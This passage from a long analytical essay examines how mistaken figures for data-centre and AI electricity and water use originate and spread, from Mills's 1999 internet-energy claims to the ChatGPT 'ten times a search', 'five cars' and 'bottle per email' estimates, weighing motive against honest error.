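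The most detailed projection for the United States comes from Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). It estimates that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Its main projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. Even the top of that range, 15.3% of US electricity, is far below the half that Mills predicted for 2010.

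The range is wide because nobody knows much about how AI servers will operate. The main projection assumes that a server answering users' requests draws 20% of its rated power when idle and works at 20% of its capacity on average. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh to the total, more than any other single change that Smith and colleagues tested. If AI chips last four years instead of five, the total falls by 59 TWh.

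The number of chips is uncertain too. Smith and colleagues rely on a market-research firm's shipment forecasts, and recent editions cut the number of AI chips expected in 2030 by as much as half. But the firm raised its revenue forecast because it expected customers to buy fewer but more powerful chips, so a forecaster who counted only chips would have concluded that demand was weakening.

Smith and colleagues also lowered their estimates for recent years slightly. Their new figure for 2024 is at the bottom of the range that Berkeley Lab published in December 2024. The Electric Power Research Institute, by contrast, has raised its projections. Its range for 2030 is 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026).

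The American and global projections for 2030 do not fit together well. World data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, about 220 TWh of it outside the United States. If the world uses 950 TWh in 2030, as the IEA projects, and the United States uses 649 TWh, as Berkeley Lab projects, the rest of the world will use about 300 TWh. Its use would grow by a little over a third in six years, while American use more than tripled. That seems unlikely, so either the IEA's projection is too low or Berkeley Lab's is too high. In 2025 the IEA expected the United States to use only about 430 TWh in 2030. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI chips.

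Estimates of present use also disagree. McCarthy (2026) cites an estimate from the Energy Institute, an industry body, that American data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* gives 256 TWh, from the International Data Center Authority, a think tank. The Energy Institute's figure is reportedly nearly 40% of the world total, which implies a total of about 800 TWh, two-thirds more than the IEA's figure for the same year. Different system boundaries may explain part of the gap. A journalist who compared the IEA's figure for one year with the Energy Institute's for the next would report a boom that came mostly from the change of source.

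Confusing power with energy can also distort these numbers. Berkeley Lab's projection of 649 TWh a year equals an average power of 74 GW. But data centre operators request much more grid capacity than they use on average, partly because they need spare equipment. Smith and colleagues assume that operators use half of what they request, and so convert the same projection into 148 GW of connections. Someone who multiplied 148 GW by the hours in a year would get 1,300 TWh, twice the projected electricity use.

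### Mills and Lovins again

Two of the opponents from 1999 now disagree about AI. Mills (2025) told a House subcommittee in April that new data centres would need 70 to 130 GW more generating capacity within about five years than grid planners had expected a couple of years earlier. He argued that efficiency would not help, because when computing becomes cheaper to run, people use so much more of it that total energy consumption rises, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. As an example, he said that a single smartphone with the efficiency of a 1984 computer would use more electricity than the building where the hearing took place.

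This time Mills's main number is plausible. Berkeley Lab's projection implies about 104 GW of additional grid connections between 2024 and 2030, which is in the middle of his range. Connections are not the same as power stations, and average demand would rise by only about 52 GW, but his estimate is much closer than in 1999, when he was off by a factor of eight.

His supporting arguments are weaker. He wrote that demand for data had grown far faster than efficiency throughout the history of computing, and that nothing suggested this would change. But between 2010 and 2018, growth in demand and gains in efficiency nearly balanced. He also repeated a consumer energy website's claim that streaming an hour of video uses more energy than one passenger's share of the fuel for a ten-mile bus ride. If 40 people share a bus that travels six miles on a gallon of diesel, each passenger's share for that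 ride is about 1.6 kWh, some 20 times Kamiya's estimate for an hour of Netflix.

Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, fears that the United States will build far too many power stations. He recalls that many officials believed the claims of 1999, and that investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded plants. In his view, today's forecasts generalise from a few places such as Northern Virginia, where the local utility reports contracts for new data centres that would draw about eight times as much power as the existing ones. In Texas, requests to connect data centres had reached 41 GW by February 2025, nearly half the state grid's record demand. Many of these projects will never be built, and the IEA also expects some planned data centres to fail.

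Part of Lovins's case now looks weaker. In May 2025 he wrote that forecasts of electricity use had soared but that actual national use had not. The IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* reports that American demand rose by 2.8% in 2024 and by 2% in 2025. The 2025 rate was more than three times the average of the previous decade. Data centres accounted for about half of the 2025 increase, whereas Lovins had thought a quarter was plausible for the rest of the decade.

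His warning about overbuilding does not depend on that figure, because demand can grow quickly and still fall short of what utilities have built for. If utilities prepare for 843 TWh and demand reaches only 521, much of their equipment will be unused, even though data centres' electricity use will have nearly tripled since 2024. The IEA expects shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment to hold back the fastest growth in the next few years, but it also sees a chance of higher demand after 2030. AI companies also increasingly depend on outside investors, so construction could stop if those investors lose confidence, a risk that models of servers do not include.

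Overestimating or underestimating demand would be expensive, and the evidence does not yet show which mistake is more likely. Lovins therefore proposes that regulators make data-centre developers guarantee payment for the power they request, backed by bonds or insurance. Insurers would then have to price the risk that a data centre never opens, and other customers would not have to pay for the power station built to supply it.

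## How much of the spread is explained by motive?

Developers would have less reason to exaggerate their power needs if they had to pay for power they never used. People who publish or repeat a wrong number rarely face a similar penalty, so self-interest can seem to explain the worst numbers.

Motive could explain the spread of a wrong number in three ways. Someone may have produced the number to serve an interest, others may have repeated it because it served theirs, or readers may have accepted it without checking because they liked it. To show that someone produced it to serve an interest, we need evidence that they knew of better inputs and chose worse ones. Knowing who paid is not enough, because a sponsor can hire a person who already agrees. To show that interest drove the repetition, we need to know whether people who gained from the number repeated it more than people who didn't.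 To show that readers accepted it because they liked it, we need evidence that the same people check an equally weak but unwelcome number more carefully, which usually takes an experiment.

### Coal and the Kyoto Protocol

Mills's connection to the coal industry was openly known. The coal-centred Western Fuels Association funded the Greening Earth Society, according to the summary accompanying the exchange between Mills and Lovins, and Mills was the society's science adviser and wrote its report. Lovins called the society a "propaganda arm" of the association in a letter that *Forbes* did not publish. Mills told Lovins that the society sponsored "one aspect" of the research and that he was also discussing the implications with the energy company Enron.

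Mills used the figure openly against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The House hearing in February 2000 was titled "Kyoto and the Internet". In the testimony that Koomey reprinted, Mills said that the digital economy needed a growing supply of cheap electricity and that coal had provided about half of the past decade's growth. He concluded that policies inspired by Kyoto were on a "collision course" with the digital economy. Koomey called this conclusion convenient for the sponsor and said it would not follow even if the number were right, since efficiency, gas and renewables could replace a lot of coal.

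Still, the argument was much more impressive if computing used 13% of US electricity rather than 3%. Mills and his sponsor therefore had a motive to prefer a high figure, but that does not show whether he believed it.

### Eight errors in the same direction

Koomey thought he could show that Mills's errors were intentional. He accused Mills of "a consistent and willful series of large errors", all of them overestimates. If each of the eight lines in Mills's table had been equally likely to be too low or too high, the chance of all eight being too high would have been 1 in 256.

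But the lines were not independent. The Berkeley Lab memo by Koomey and colleagues shows that five of them (office PCs, home PCs, web servers and both groups of routers) were too high because they started from the same round figure of about 1 kW per machine. That leaves four separate judgements: the kilowatt, the power of a mainframe, the power of a telephone exchange and the electricity needed to make a PC. If each was equally likely to be too high or too low, all four would be too high one time in sixteen.

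Some ordinary mistakes also push in only one direction. For example, anyone who works from the ratings on labels will overestimate every device's power use. In his emails with Mills, Lovins put the usual overestimate for PCs at a factor of 3 to 5.5. Koomey himself attributed Mills's confusion of web sites with servers to the web's "confusing terminology". The direction of the errors suggests bias, but it can't show that it was deliberate.

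What Mills knew is better evidence of motive. His report cited a survey that found people spent seven hours a month online, but he used another that found 12 hours a week. He was on the memo's distribution list in December 1999, yet two months later he assured Congress that an internet-ready PC was a 1,000-watt device. His testimony is hard to explain as a mistake. Koomey later accused him of cherry-picking numbers to suit his narrative.

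Other details suggest that he believed his total. He wrote in an email that he had left out the air conditioning for internet providers' servers, which he thought used as much electricity as the servers themselves. By his own figures, including it could have added about 52 TWh, and someone determined to inflate the total would hardly have left it out. His misreading of the government survey also seemed to confirm his estimate. In emails he had not written for publication, he called it "inconceivable" that the estimate was many times too high.

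The most likely explanation is that Mills was convinced from the start and chose uncertain inputs to fit his view. He told Congress that he had been publishing on the benefits of electrification since 1991, so the coal group probably paid for a view he already held. Honest conviction could have produced the original estimate, but it is a weaker excuse for repeating the 1,000-watt figure after others had measured the machines.

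### Coal, wind and the same forecast

Some of coal's allies, including the West Virginia Coal Association, repeated the claim. If coal's interest had driven its spread, they should have done most of the repeating, but Munder also used the 50% forecast to advertise a fund of alternative-energy stocks. Coal companies and wind investors compete to supply electricity, but both gain when people expect demand to soar.

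Of the fifteen repetitions listed earlier, five came from investment banks and one from EPRI, the utilities' research institute. The other nine came from newspapers, magazines and a news website with no obvious stake in electricity demand. This count is only a rough test of motive, because nobody recorded who saw the figure and decided not to print it. But it fits the view of Koomey and colleagues that the claim spread partly because people assumed such an important industry must use a lot of electricity. People who assumed this may have accepted the number whether or not they wanted it to be true.

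The debate over Arctic oil provides clearer evidence of motive, because both sides chose from the same Geological Survey results and few advocates disputed the science. Supporters of drilling could quote more than even the 16 billion barrels by citing the 20 to 30 billion in the ground, whether or not anyone could extract them, while opponents could quote zero. Motive is the best explanation when people's choice of number follows their position this closely.

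The 50% forecast may also have received little scrutiny because it suited so many people. Berkeley Lab checked the 8% claim within about six months. American Scientist noted that the forecast had no supporting documentation, yet in 2002 Koomey and colleagues still described it as heavily cited but largely unanalysed. But forecasts are also harder to refute than claims about the present.

### A figure that flatters AI

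Industries can also benefit from unsupported numbers that make them look good. One popular claim is that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by 5 to 10%. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. BCG wrote that "research shows" AI could achieve this by 2030 with proven applications, and said the saving would equal the European Union's total annual emissions. A second BCG report, which Google commissioned in 2023, repeated the range.

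Neither report published the calculation. BCG referred to its experience of using AI to improve clients' operations, and the 2023 report described suitable kinds of project without showing how their savings added up to a share of the world's emissions. Such a calculation would need to estimate emissions without AI, estimate how many organisations could achieve the same savings as BCG's clients, and allow for rebound effects, in which cheaper production leads people to produce more. The comparison with Europe is also loose, because the top of the range is twice the bottom and both cannot equal one region's emissions.

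Google's funding cannot explain where the 5 to 10% figure came from, because BCG had published it two years earlier. It does help explain why the figure was repeated, and a 2023 headline credited the claim to Google. BCG had its own interest in promoting AI projects, but nobody can tell whether that affected the estimate. Mills published a table in which critics could find mistakes, but BCG's figure came without a calculation, so it could be too high, too low or about right.

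Luccioni and colleagues also have interests. Three of the four worked for companies in AI or data science, and the paper recommends an energy rating that two of them created. This does not weaken their main criticism, because anyone can check that the calculation is missing from the BCG reports.

### The correctors' interests

Mills's critics were not neutral either. The Environmental Protection Agency requested the Berkeley memo and funded Koomey's rebuttal, and one of its officials, Skip Laitner, co-wrote the 2002 review. The agency also ran Energy Star, a programme that promotes efficient equipment. In June 1999 an agency official, two Berkeley Lab researchers and a representative of an electronics trade group signed a letter to *Forbes* complaining that the article ignored such efforts. One of the researchers, Bruce Nordman, later worked on the memo. Koomey's website lists AMD, IBM, Intel,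 Microsoft and Lovins's institute among his clients.

Mills complained to Congress that the laboratory had never asked him to clarify his assumptions and suggested that it had motives other than scholarship. Koomey replied that his group had little time and had concentrated on the assumptions Mills had documented.

All these interests favoured a low estimate. But the memo's known error, on office PCs, was in Mills's favour. Brian Hayes, who had no part in the original dispute, also got readings far below 1,000 watts.

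Some of Koomey's later claims favoured his own position. His 2013 summary overstated Mills's error on the iPhone. In 2000 he had written that nobody knew whether the indirect energy savings from computing were large enough to matter, but in *Debunking the myth of the internet as energy hog, again* he was confident that its environmental benefits "vastly outweigh" the impact of the electricity it uses. He may have seen better evidence in between, but this claim resembles BCG's and needs the same kind of support.

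In the streaming dispute, Laura Marks, a media scholar at Simon Fraser University, accused the IEA of trying to discredit The Shift Project. In her view, the agency represents energy producers and wants to reassure the public about computing's growing energy use. But energy producers also gain from high forecasts, as the coal group's use of Mills's report shows. The same interest could therefore account for a number that was too high in 1999 and one that was supposedly too low in 2020, so it explains neither. Marks also concedes that Kamiya ended by repeating the think tank's recommendations. She was lenient toward The Shift Project, treating the unit error as a slip of the tongue although the think tank had found it in its spreadsheet.

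In *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming*, Keilbach (2025) argues that confusing and incomplete data serve streaming companies, and that studies often reach conclusions that suit whoever commissioned them. She compares two studies from 2021. Netflix helped to fund the Carbon Trust's study, which found that streaming has a small footprint. Television broadcasters and transmitter operators sponsored the consultancy Carnstone's study, which found that broadcasting through transmitters used the least energy.

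Yet the two studies nearly agree about streaming. Carnstone estimated that it emits 26 g of carbon dioxide equivalent an hour, compared with 3 g for broadcasting. These figures appear to leave out the screen, since the 14 watt-hours Carnstone gives for an hour of broadcasting would not run a large television. The Carbon Trust estimated 55 g for streaming with the screen and 27 g for delivery alone. So sponsors with opposite interests paid for almost the same estimate. The studies differed in what they compared streaming with. Carnstone chose broadcasting, and the Carbon Trust chose microwaving popcorn for four minutes, which emits 16 g.

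This supports Keilbach's point that sponsors can benefit from the choice of question. Her wider argument about opacity is harder to test. Netflix's environmental and social report grew from eight pages to eighty, and she sees the extra data as another source of confusion. If both silence and disclosure count as opacity, it is unclear what evidence would contradict her argument. But she identifies real gaps in the company's reporting. Netflix attributes 5% or less of its footprint to streaming because it leaves out networks and viewers' devices, and leaving them out makes the company look better whether or not anyone intended that.

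### Do people check unwelcome numbers more carefully?

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and three colleagues published the best-known experiment on this question in 2017. They gave about 1,100 Americans a table of results from an invented study and asked what it showed. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, but a common mistake is to compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

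Kahan and his colleagues showed some participants a table about a skin cream and others a table about gun control, and varied which answer was correct. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table. They also did better on the gun control table when the correct answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't. The researchers called this *motivated numeracy*, meaning that people use their skill with numbers to defend their own side.

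Later studies have mostly failed to confirm Kahan's result. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite one successful replication, in Australia, along with six failures and three mixed results. The original researchers had suggested that unrepresentative samples might explain the failures, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel that one of the original researchers had confirmed was suitable. Across five political topics, skill with numbers helped just as much when the correct answer was unwelcome. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found biased reasoning, but its test of whether skill with numbers made the bias worse was inconclusive. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) still presents Kahan's result as established.

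The 2023 study still found a simpler bias. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. After the researchers allowed for what participants already believed about the topic, politics still made a difference of 8 points, and prior belief made a separate difference of 6. People therefore seem to be less critical of numbers they expect, as well as numbers they like.

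A gap of nine points is modest for one reader, but it could matter when many people review a figure in turn. Suppose five editors see a wrong number, and each has a 40% chance of catching it if it is unwelcome and a 31% chance if it is welcome. All five would miss the unwelcome number about 8% of the time and the welcome one about 16% of the time. These catch rates are invented, and editors rarely see the underlying data, but a weak preference could plausibly double a wrong number's chance of getting past every editor.

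### How far honest error goes

Honest error is enough to explain how several of these numbers began. The Shift Project published the spreadsheet that contained its unit error, which someone trying to hide a mistake would be unlikely to do. Clemmensen said plainly that her power-quality estimate was simple and rough. Deadlines and respectable-looking sources can explain why most of the journalists repeated such figures.

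Motive better explains which numbers get funding and publicity. Mills might not have written his report without the coal group's money, and fewer reporters would have seen his figures without the trade groups' press releases. Motive also more naturally explains why someone keeps using a number after seeing measurements that contradict it. But it is a poor predictor of the size of an error. A consultant to a coal group and a think tank that campaigns against fossil fuels each published a figure at least eight times too high.

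## Do the figures for AI's energy and water use repeat these errors?

Of four popular figures for AI's energy and water use, two began as rough estimates for a single chatbot reply, one as an extreme case in a research paper, and one as a misprint in a Chilean government document. People then applied most of them to cases they did not fit. Models have also grown so much that one of the figures is now far too low for the largest ones.

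### Ten times a Google search

A question to ChatGPT supposedly uses 3 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, ten times as much as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced this figure to two statements. In 2009, Google wrote in a blog post that an average search used 0.3 Wh. In 2023, John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. Alex de Vries combined the two in a paper that October and put an exchange at about 3 Wh.

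Neither statement was about ChatGPT. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, or with Microsoft, which supplied its computing power. He may have meant money rather than electricity, because the Reuters article was about a "billion-dollar search problem", and a reply can be expensive just because it needs expensive chips. The search figure was also out of date, since Google's searches now rely on AI models that did not exist in 2009.

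According to *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, de Vries instead relied on an estimate of ChatGPT's computing needs from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. That estimate assumed that a typical question and its context came to 4,000 tokens and the reply to 2,000. (A token is a piece of text averaging three-quarters of a word, so the reply would be 1,500 words long.) De Vries then assumed that the chips always drew their maximum power. The two routes give about the same total, but both depend on weak inputs, so their agreement is no more reassuring than the agreement between Mills's and Luke's iPhone figures.

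In April 2025 Luccioni and colleagues examined 100 news articles from a Google News search for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 gave the 3 Wh figure or the comparison with a search. Another 22 gave some other precise number, often a comparison with households or light bulbs that may derive from the same 3 Wh. None of these 75 articles mentioned uncertainty or named a source for its estimate. Only five articles included a caution or a statement that nobody outside the companies knew the true figure. A single search phrase gives a narrow sample of journalism, but these are the articles a reader searching for that phrase would have found.

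People with opposite aims used the same number, as they had with the forecasts of 1999. The Washington Post's *To compete with China on AI, we need a lot more power* (2024), an opinion piece, used it to argue for a larger electricity supply. Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a campaign group's attack on the industry's environmental record, used it as a warning. Both also confused power with energy. The opinion piece referred to "10 times the wattage", and the campaigners wrote that ChatGPT uses over 500,000 kilowatts every day. They probably meant 500,000 kilowatt-hours. Drawing 500,000 kilowatts all day would use 24 times that much energy.

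### What the newer estimates leave out

Epoch AI redid the calculation in early 2025 for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. To produce one token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations for each of its active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses for that token. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters and a 500-token reply, so a reply requires 100 trillion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform almost 1,000 trillion operations a second, but Epoch AI assumed it achieves only a tenth of that in practice. A reply therefore takes one chip about one second. With its share of the server and cooling, the chip draws about 1,050 W. Running at that power for one second uses 0.29 Wh, which Epoch AI rounds to 0.3.

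OpenAI has not published the model's size, so most of these inputs are informed guesses. Epoch AI found that other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh. Its own estimate is lower than de Vries's mainly because it assumes a shorter reply and partly because it assumes a newer chip.

Two companies published their own figures later that year. In June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. As WIRED pointed out, he did not define an average query or say whether the figure included training. Google gave much more detail in August. It reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, counting the energy used by idle machines and data centre overheads as well as by the chips.

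In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, Joshi objected that Google had published only the energy use of the median prompt, the one in the middle when all prompts are ranked by energy use. Google explained that a few prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, which makes the mean a poor guide to a typical user's impact. That is a good reason to report the median, but the total energy used by all prompts depends on the mean.

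The mean could be much higher than the median. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated energy use from models' public response speeds and the hardware they probably run on. They found that o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, use more than 33 Wh for a long prompt. If 5 prompts in 100 used 33 Wh and the rest used 0.3 Wh, the median would be 0.3 Wh, but the mean would be 1.9 Wh, more than six times as much.

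| Estimate | What it covers | Wh |
|---|---|---|
| De Vries, 2023 | One exchange with a chatbot | 3 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Typical text query to GPT-4o | 0.3 |
| Google, May 2025 | Median text prompt to Gemini | 0.24 |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | "Average" ChatGPT query | 0.34 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | GPT-4o query with a 200-page document | 40 |
| Jegham and colleagues, 2025 | Long prompt to o3 or DeepSeek-R1 | Over 33 |

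Global Footprint Network's *QUESTION re energy consumption of AI for report* (2026) also cites a 2026 modelling study in *Joule*, with a median of 0.31 Wh and the middle half of values between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. About 0.3 Wh therefore looks fairly reliable for a short text question.

But that figure shouldn't be applied to earlier years. Google reported that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, which implies almost 8 Wh in May 2024. If ChatGPT was similar to Gemini, de Vries's 3 Wh may have been about right for 2023, or even too low, although it was poorly sourced.

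Some coverage of Epoch AI's estimate also reused the old figure for search. PC Gamer's *New research says ChatGPT likely consumes 10 times less energy* said a ChatGPT query now used about as much energy as a Google search. This compares a 2025 estimate for ChatGPT with a 2009 figure for Google.

Joshi also objected that Google left out images and video, and wrote that chatbot text takes comfortably less energy than any other kind of output. Whether text takes less energy than images depends on the model. In the tests that Luccioni and colleagues list, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL used 1.6 Wh per image, while the text models Llama 3 70B and Command-R Plus used 1.7 and 3.4 Wh per reply, counting only the energy used by the chips. Food & Water Watch's claim that an image can take as much electricity as charging a phone is another extreme case, since a recent iPhone's battery holds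 about 14 Wh.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate well how much energy training adds to each prompt. Andy Masley, an independent writer who has checked many claims about AI's environmental impact, first estimated that training GPT-4 added 0.3 Wh per prompt. He later raised this to 1 Wh because he had overestimated the number of prompts the training energy should be divided among. He described the change as an increase from 10% to 33%, which is right if answering a prompt uses 3 Wh. If answering uses 0.3 Wh, the 1 Wh for training would be most of the total.

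Figures per query are even less informative about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. At Epoch AI's rate of 0.3 Wh for 500 tokens from GPT-4o, an agent that wrote a million tokens in a day would use 0.6 kWh, more than half of what a refrigerator uses in a day. The true figure could be well above or below that, because agents also read a lot of text and today's models differ from GPT-4o.

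More broadly, Joshi complains that companies publish a tiny figure per query to distract from their rapidly growing totals. A simple calculation partly supports him. In early 2025 ChatGPT users sent about a billion messages a day. At 0.3 Wh each, those messages would use 0.11 TWh a year, less than a thousandth of the electricity used by American data centres. Either ordinary chat is a very small part of what data centres do, or the mean energy use per message is well above 0.3 Wh. Either way, the figure for one query can't explain the growth in total demand.

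### Five cars

The comparison with cars comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and two colleagues, who estimated the emissions from training several language models. Their largest estimate by far was for an architecture search, in which a computer tries many model designs to find the best one. They calculated that a search described by Google researchers would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel. The smallest training job in the paper emitted 12 kg, about 24,000 times less.

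Specialists could see that the search was exceptional. But one of the researchers publicised the paper by tweeting a table that included the five-car figure, and *MIT Technology Review* and *Forbes* reported it. *MIT Technology Review* said in its headline that training a single model "can" emit this much, but many later readers overlooked the "can". This is the reverse of the mistake over South Fork's homes, because people took a particular case for the average. Nine of the 100 articles in the 2025 sample still repeated the claim.

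Since then, the largest models have exceeded the five-car estimate of 284 tonnes. Training GPT-3, from 2020, emitted 552 tonnes, or almost ten cars' worth. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes for its Llama 3 family of models, or about 200 cars' worth. Luccioni and colleagues, who include Strubell, write that recent reports of training emissions for language models typically exceed the five-car estimate. But only four of the eleven entries in their own table do, and the smallest model emitted 0.3 tonnes. The estimate is still too high for most models, although it is far too low for those that attract the most attention.

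The 284-tonne figure may itself have been wrong. Patterson and others found in 2021 that outside estimates of training emissions were off by factors of 100 to 100,000, according to a research summary in ITK Dev's *Project*. If the estimate for the architecture search was too high by a factor of 100, the low end of that range, the search emitted about 3 tonnes, a twentieth of one car's lifetime emissions.

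### A bottle of water per email

Data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, and many of the power stations that supply them evaporate water too. In a 2023 paper, Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, and three colleagues counted both uses and estimated that GPT-3 used half a litre of water for every 10 to 50 replies, depending on where it ran. Fortune's *AI ChatGPT usage fuels spike in Microsoft water consumption* (2023) gave the range as 5 to 50.

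In September 2024 *The Washington Post* published a much higher figure that Ren had calculated for GPT-4. *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* (Crouse, 2024) reported that a single 100-word email took 519 millilitres (ml) of water, slightly more than a bottle.

The formula had hardly changed. It multiplies the energy a reply uses by the water used per kilowatt-hour, for which the 2023 paper gives American averages of 0.55 litres in the data centre and 3.14 litres at the power station. The paper put a GPT-3 reply at 4 Wh, which comes to 17 ml with an allowance for the data centre's overheads, or about 30 replies to a bottle. For GPT-4 the *Post* used 140 Wh. Multiplying that by 3.69 litres per kilowatt-hour, the sum of the two averages, gives 517 ml, almost exactly the published figure. The estimate rose from a thirtieth of a bottle to a whole one because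 the *Post* assumed that a reply used 35 times as much energy.

Even the 4 Wh figure was poorly supported. One of its two sources was a test of BLOOM, an open model, in which researchers served so few users that the server's idle power made up 80% of the energy used.

Many readers also misunderstood the system boundary. On the averages above, only 15% of the water evaporates in the data centre, but FlowingData's *Energy used to generate an email with AI* (2024) attributed the whole bottle to cooling data centres. The power stations' share explains much of the variation among states. Digital Trends repeated the *Post*'s figures of 235 ml for an email in Texas and 1,408 ml in Washington State. Washington gets about 65% of its electricity from hydroelectric dams, and the method counts water that evaporates from their reservoirs. Most of that water would evaporate whether or not anyone used AI.

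The activity said to use a bottle of water also changed. Smithsonian Magazine's *With AI on the rise, what will be the environmental impacts* cites a March 2024 *Forbes* article for the claim that a "single conversation" with ChatGPT uses about a bottle. That article appeared before the *Post*'s, so it probably turned GPT-3's 10 to 50 replies into one conversation. A flyer from the Indiana Geological and Water Survey then merged the two versions, attributing both the bottle and the 140 Wh to a conversation. On social media, the claim was often a bottle per prompt.

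### Why 140 watt-hours was implausible

Several people showed that the energy figure could not be right, even though they didn't know how anyone had calculated it. Eighteen days after the *Post*'s article, Stevens (2024) described in *Quickpost* hearing on a Belgian podcast that a 100-word email took 70 Wh, half the *Post*'s figure. He calculated that if ChatGPT wrote the email in ten seconds, it would need 25 kW, almost three times the most his house could draw from the grid.

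An OpenAI employee compared the claim with the company's prices. According to *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* (hauntsaninja, 2025), OpenAI charged at most 0.12 cents for 100 words from GPT-4o, while 140 Wh of electricity would cost about 0.84 cents. OpenAI would therefore have spent at least $7 on electricity for every dollar it charged. The comparison is imperfect because the *Post*'s figure was for GPT-4, an older and more expensive model. But even GPT-4's original price, about six times that of GPT-4o, or up to 0.72 cents, would not have covered the electricity.

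In *I might have found the specific way*, Masley checked the 140 Wh figure against the hardware. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kW, so 140 Wh would run a whole server for 50 seconds. In practice, a server handles many requests at once and finishes each in a few seconds.

Comparing the figure with a known total leads to the same conclusion. At 140 Wh each, a billion messages a day would use 51 TWh a year, more than a quarter of the electricity that all American data centres used in 2024. The same comparison cannot rule out 3 Wh per message, which would come to only 1.1 TWh a year.

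### Where the 140 watt-hours came from

Ren did not publish his calculation, so Masley tried to reconstruct it. On a podcast, Ren had said that writing two emails with GPT-4 took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile, or about 137 Wh per email. He had also said that he interpolated from small open models, using a rumour that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters. Ren's team had estimated that Llama-3-70B, with 70 billion parameters, used 17 Wh to write 500 words, or 5.1 Wh for 150 words. If the rumour was right, GPT-4 was about 26 times as large, and 26 times 5.1 Wh is about 133 Wh, close to Ren's figure.

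If Ren did reason this way, Masley argued, four errors multiplied:

| Suspected error | Too high by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Counting all of GPT-4's parameters, although it reportedly used only about 280 billion at a time | 6 |
| Assuming that energy rises in proportion to the length of the reply | 1.5 |
| Relying on tests much less efficient than commercial services | 4–20 |
| Presenting an estimate for 150 words as one for 100 | 1.5 |
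| All four together | 54–270 |

Correcting them would leave 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. The arithmetic in Masley's reconstruction fits, but the reconstruction is a conjecture. He chose the 150-word email because it is the middle of a range that Ren mentioned, and a different length would not have produced 140 Wh.

Ren gave a different account in an email quoted in Sentient Media's *Everyone’s Talking About ChatGPT’s Water Use*. He wrote that the energy estimate came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a free tool for estimating AI's environmental impact. Rincé and Banse (2025), in *EcoLogits*, explain that when a company keeps its model's details secret, they have to make "educated guesses" about its size and hardware. Science Feedback tried the tool in early 2025 for *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* and got 55 Wh for a tweet written by GPT-4. A tweet is at most about 50 words, so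 a 100-word email would take at least 110 Wh at that rate.

Ren's explanation therefore fits the number well. It is also consistent with his remark about interpolation, because EcoLogits scaled measurements of open models according to a model's estimated size. If he simply used the tool's output, some of the errors on Masley's list never happened, but the main weakness remains.

EcoLogits's developers have acknowledged that weakness. A user called cleophass pointed out on the project's discussion page that the tool estimated as much as 35 Wh for a GPT-4o reply, while Jegham and colleagues estimated 0.42 Wh. The developers answered that their method "might overshoot", mainly because they had taken their measurements under conditions far from those of a large commercial service.

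In another discussion, opened by a user called samber, they were more defensive. They noted that OpenAI had funded Epoch AI in the past, and objected that Epoch AI's estimate implied about 500 tokens a second when ChatGPT delivered only 50 or 60. They were right to mention the funding, but they confused the speed one user receives with the total output of a chip, which produces 500 tokens a second if it serves ten users at 50 each.

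Later versions of the tool account for this. The *Methodology* of Haverford College's AI Impact Tracker follows the 2025 method, which divides a server's energy among 64 simultaneous requests. Dividing 140 Wh by 64 gives 2.2 Wh, which is within Masley's range. The real reduction would be smaller, because a server handling many requests at once takes longer over each reply.

### What Ren says now

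Ren told Sentient Media that his 2024 estimate was "time-specific, assumption-based" and that people should not apply it to AI in general or to today's systems. In May 2026 Masley reported, after an exchange of emails, that Ren now puts an average chatbot prompt at about 15 ml of water, about 5 ml of which is used in the data centre. EcoLogits currently gives 6 ml for an email.

The two men still disagree about what went wrong. Ren considers his estimate the best possible at the time, and notes that the lower figures are consistent with Google's 33-fold improvement. Dividing 519 ml by 33 does give about 16 ml. But efficiency gains cannot fully explain the difference, because the price and server checks apply to 2024. Even the 8 Wh that Google's figures imply for May 2024 is only about a seventeenth of 140 Wh.

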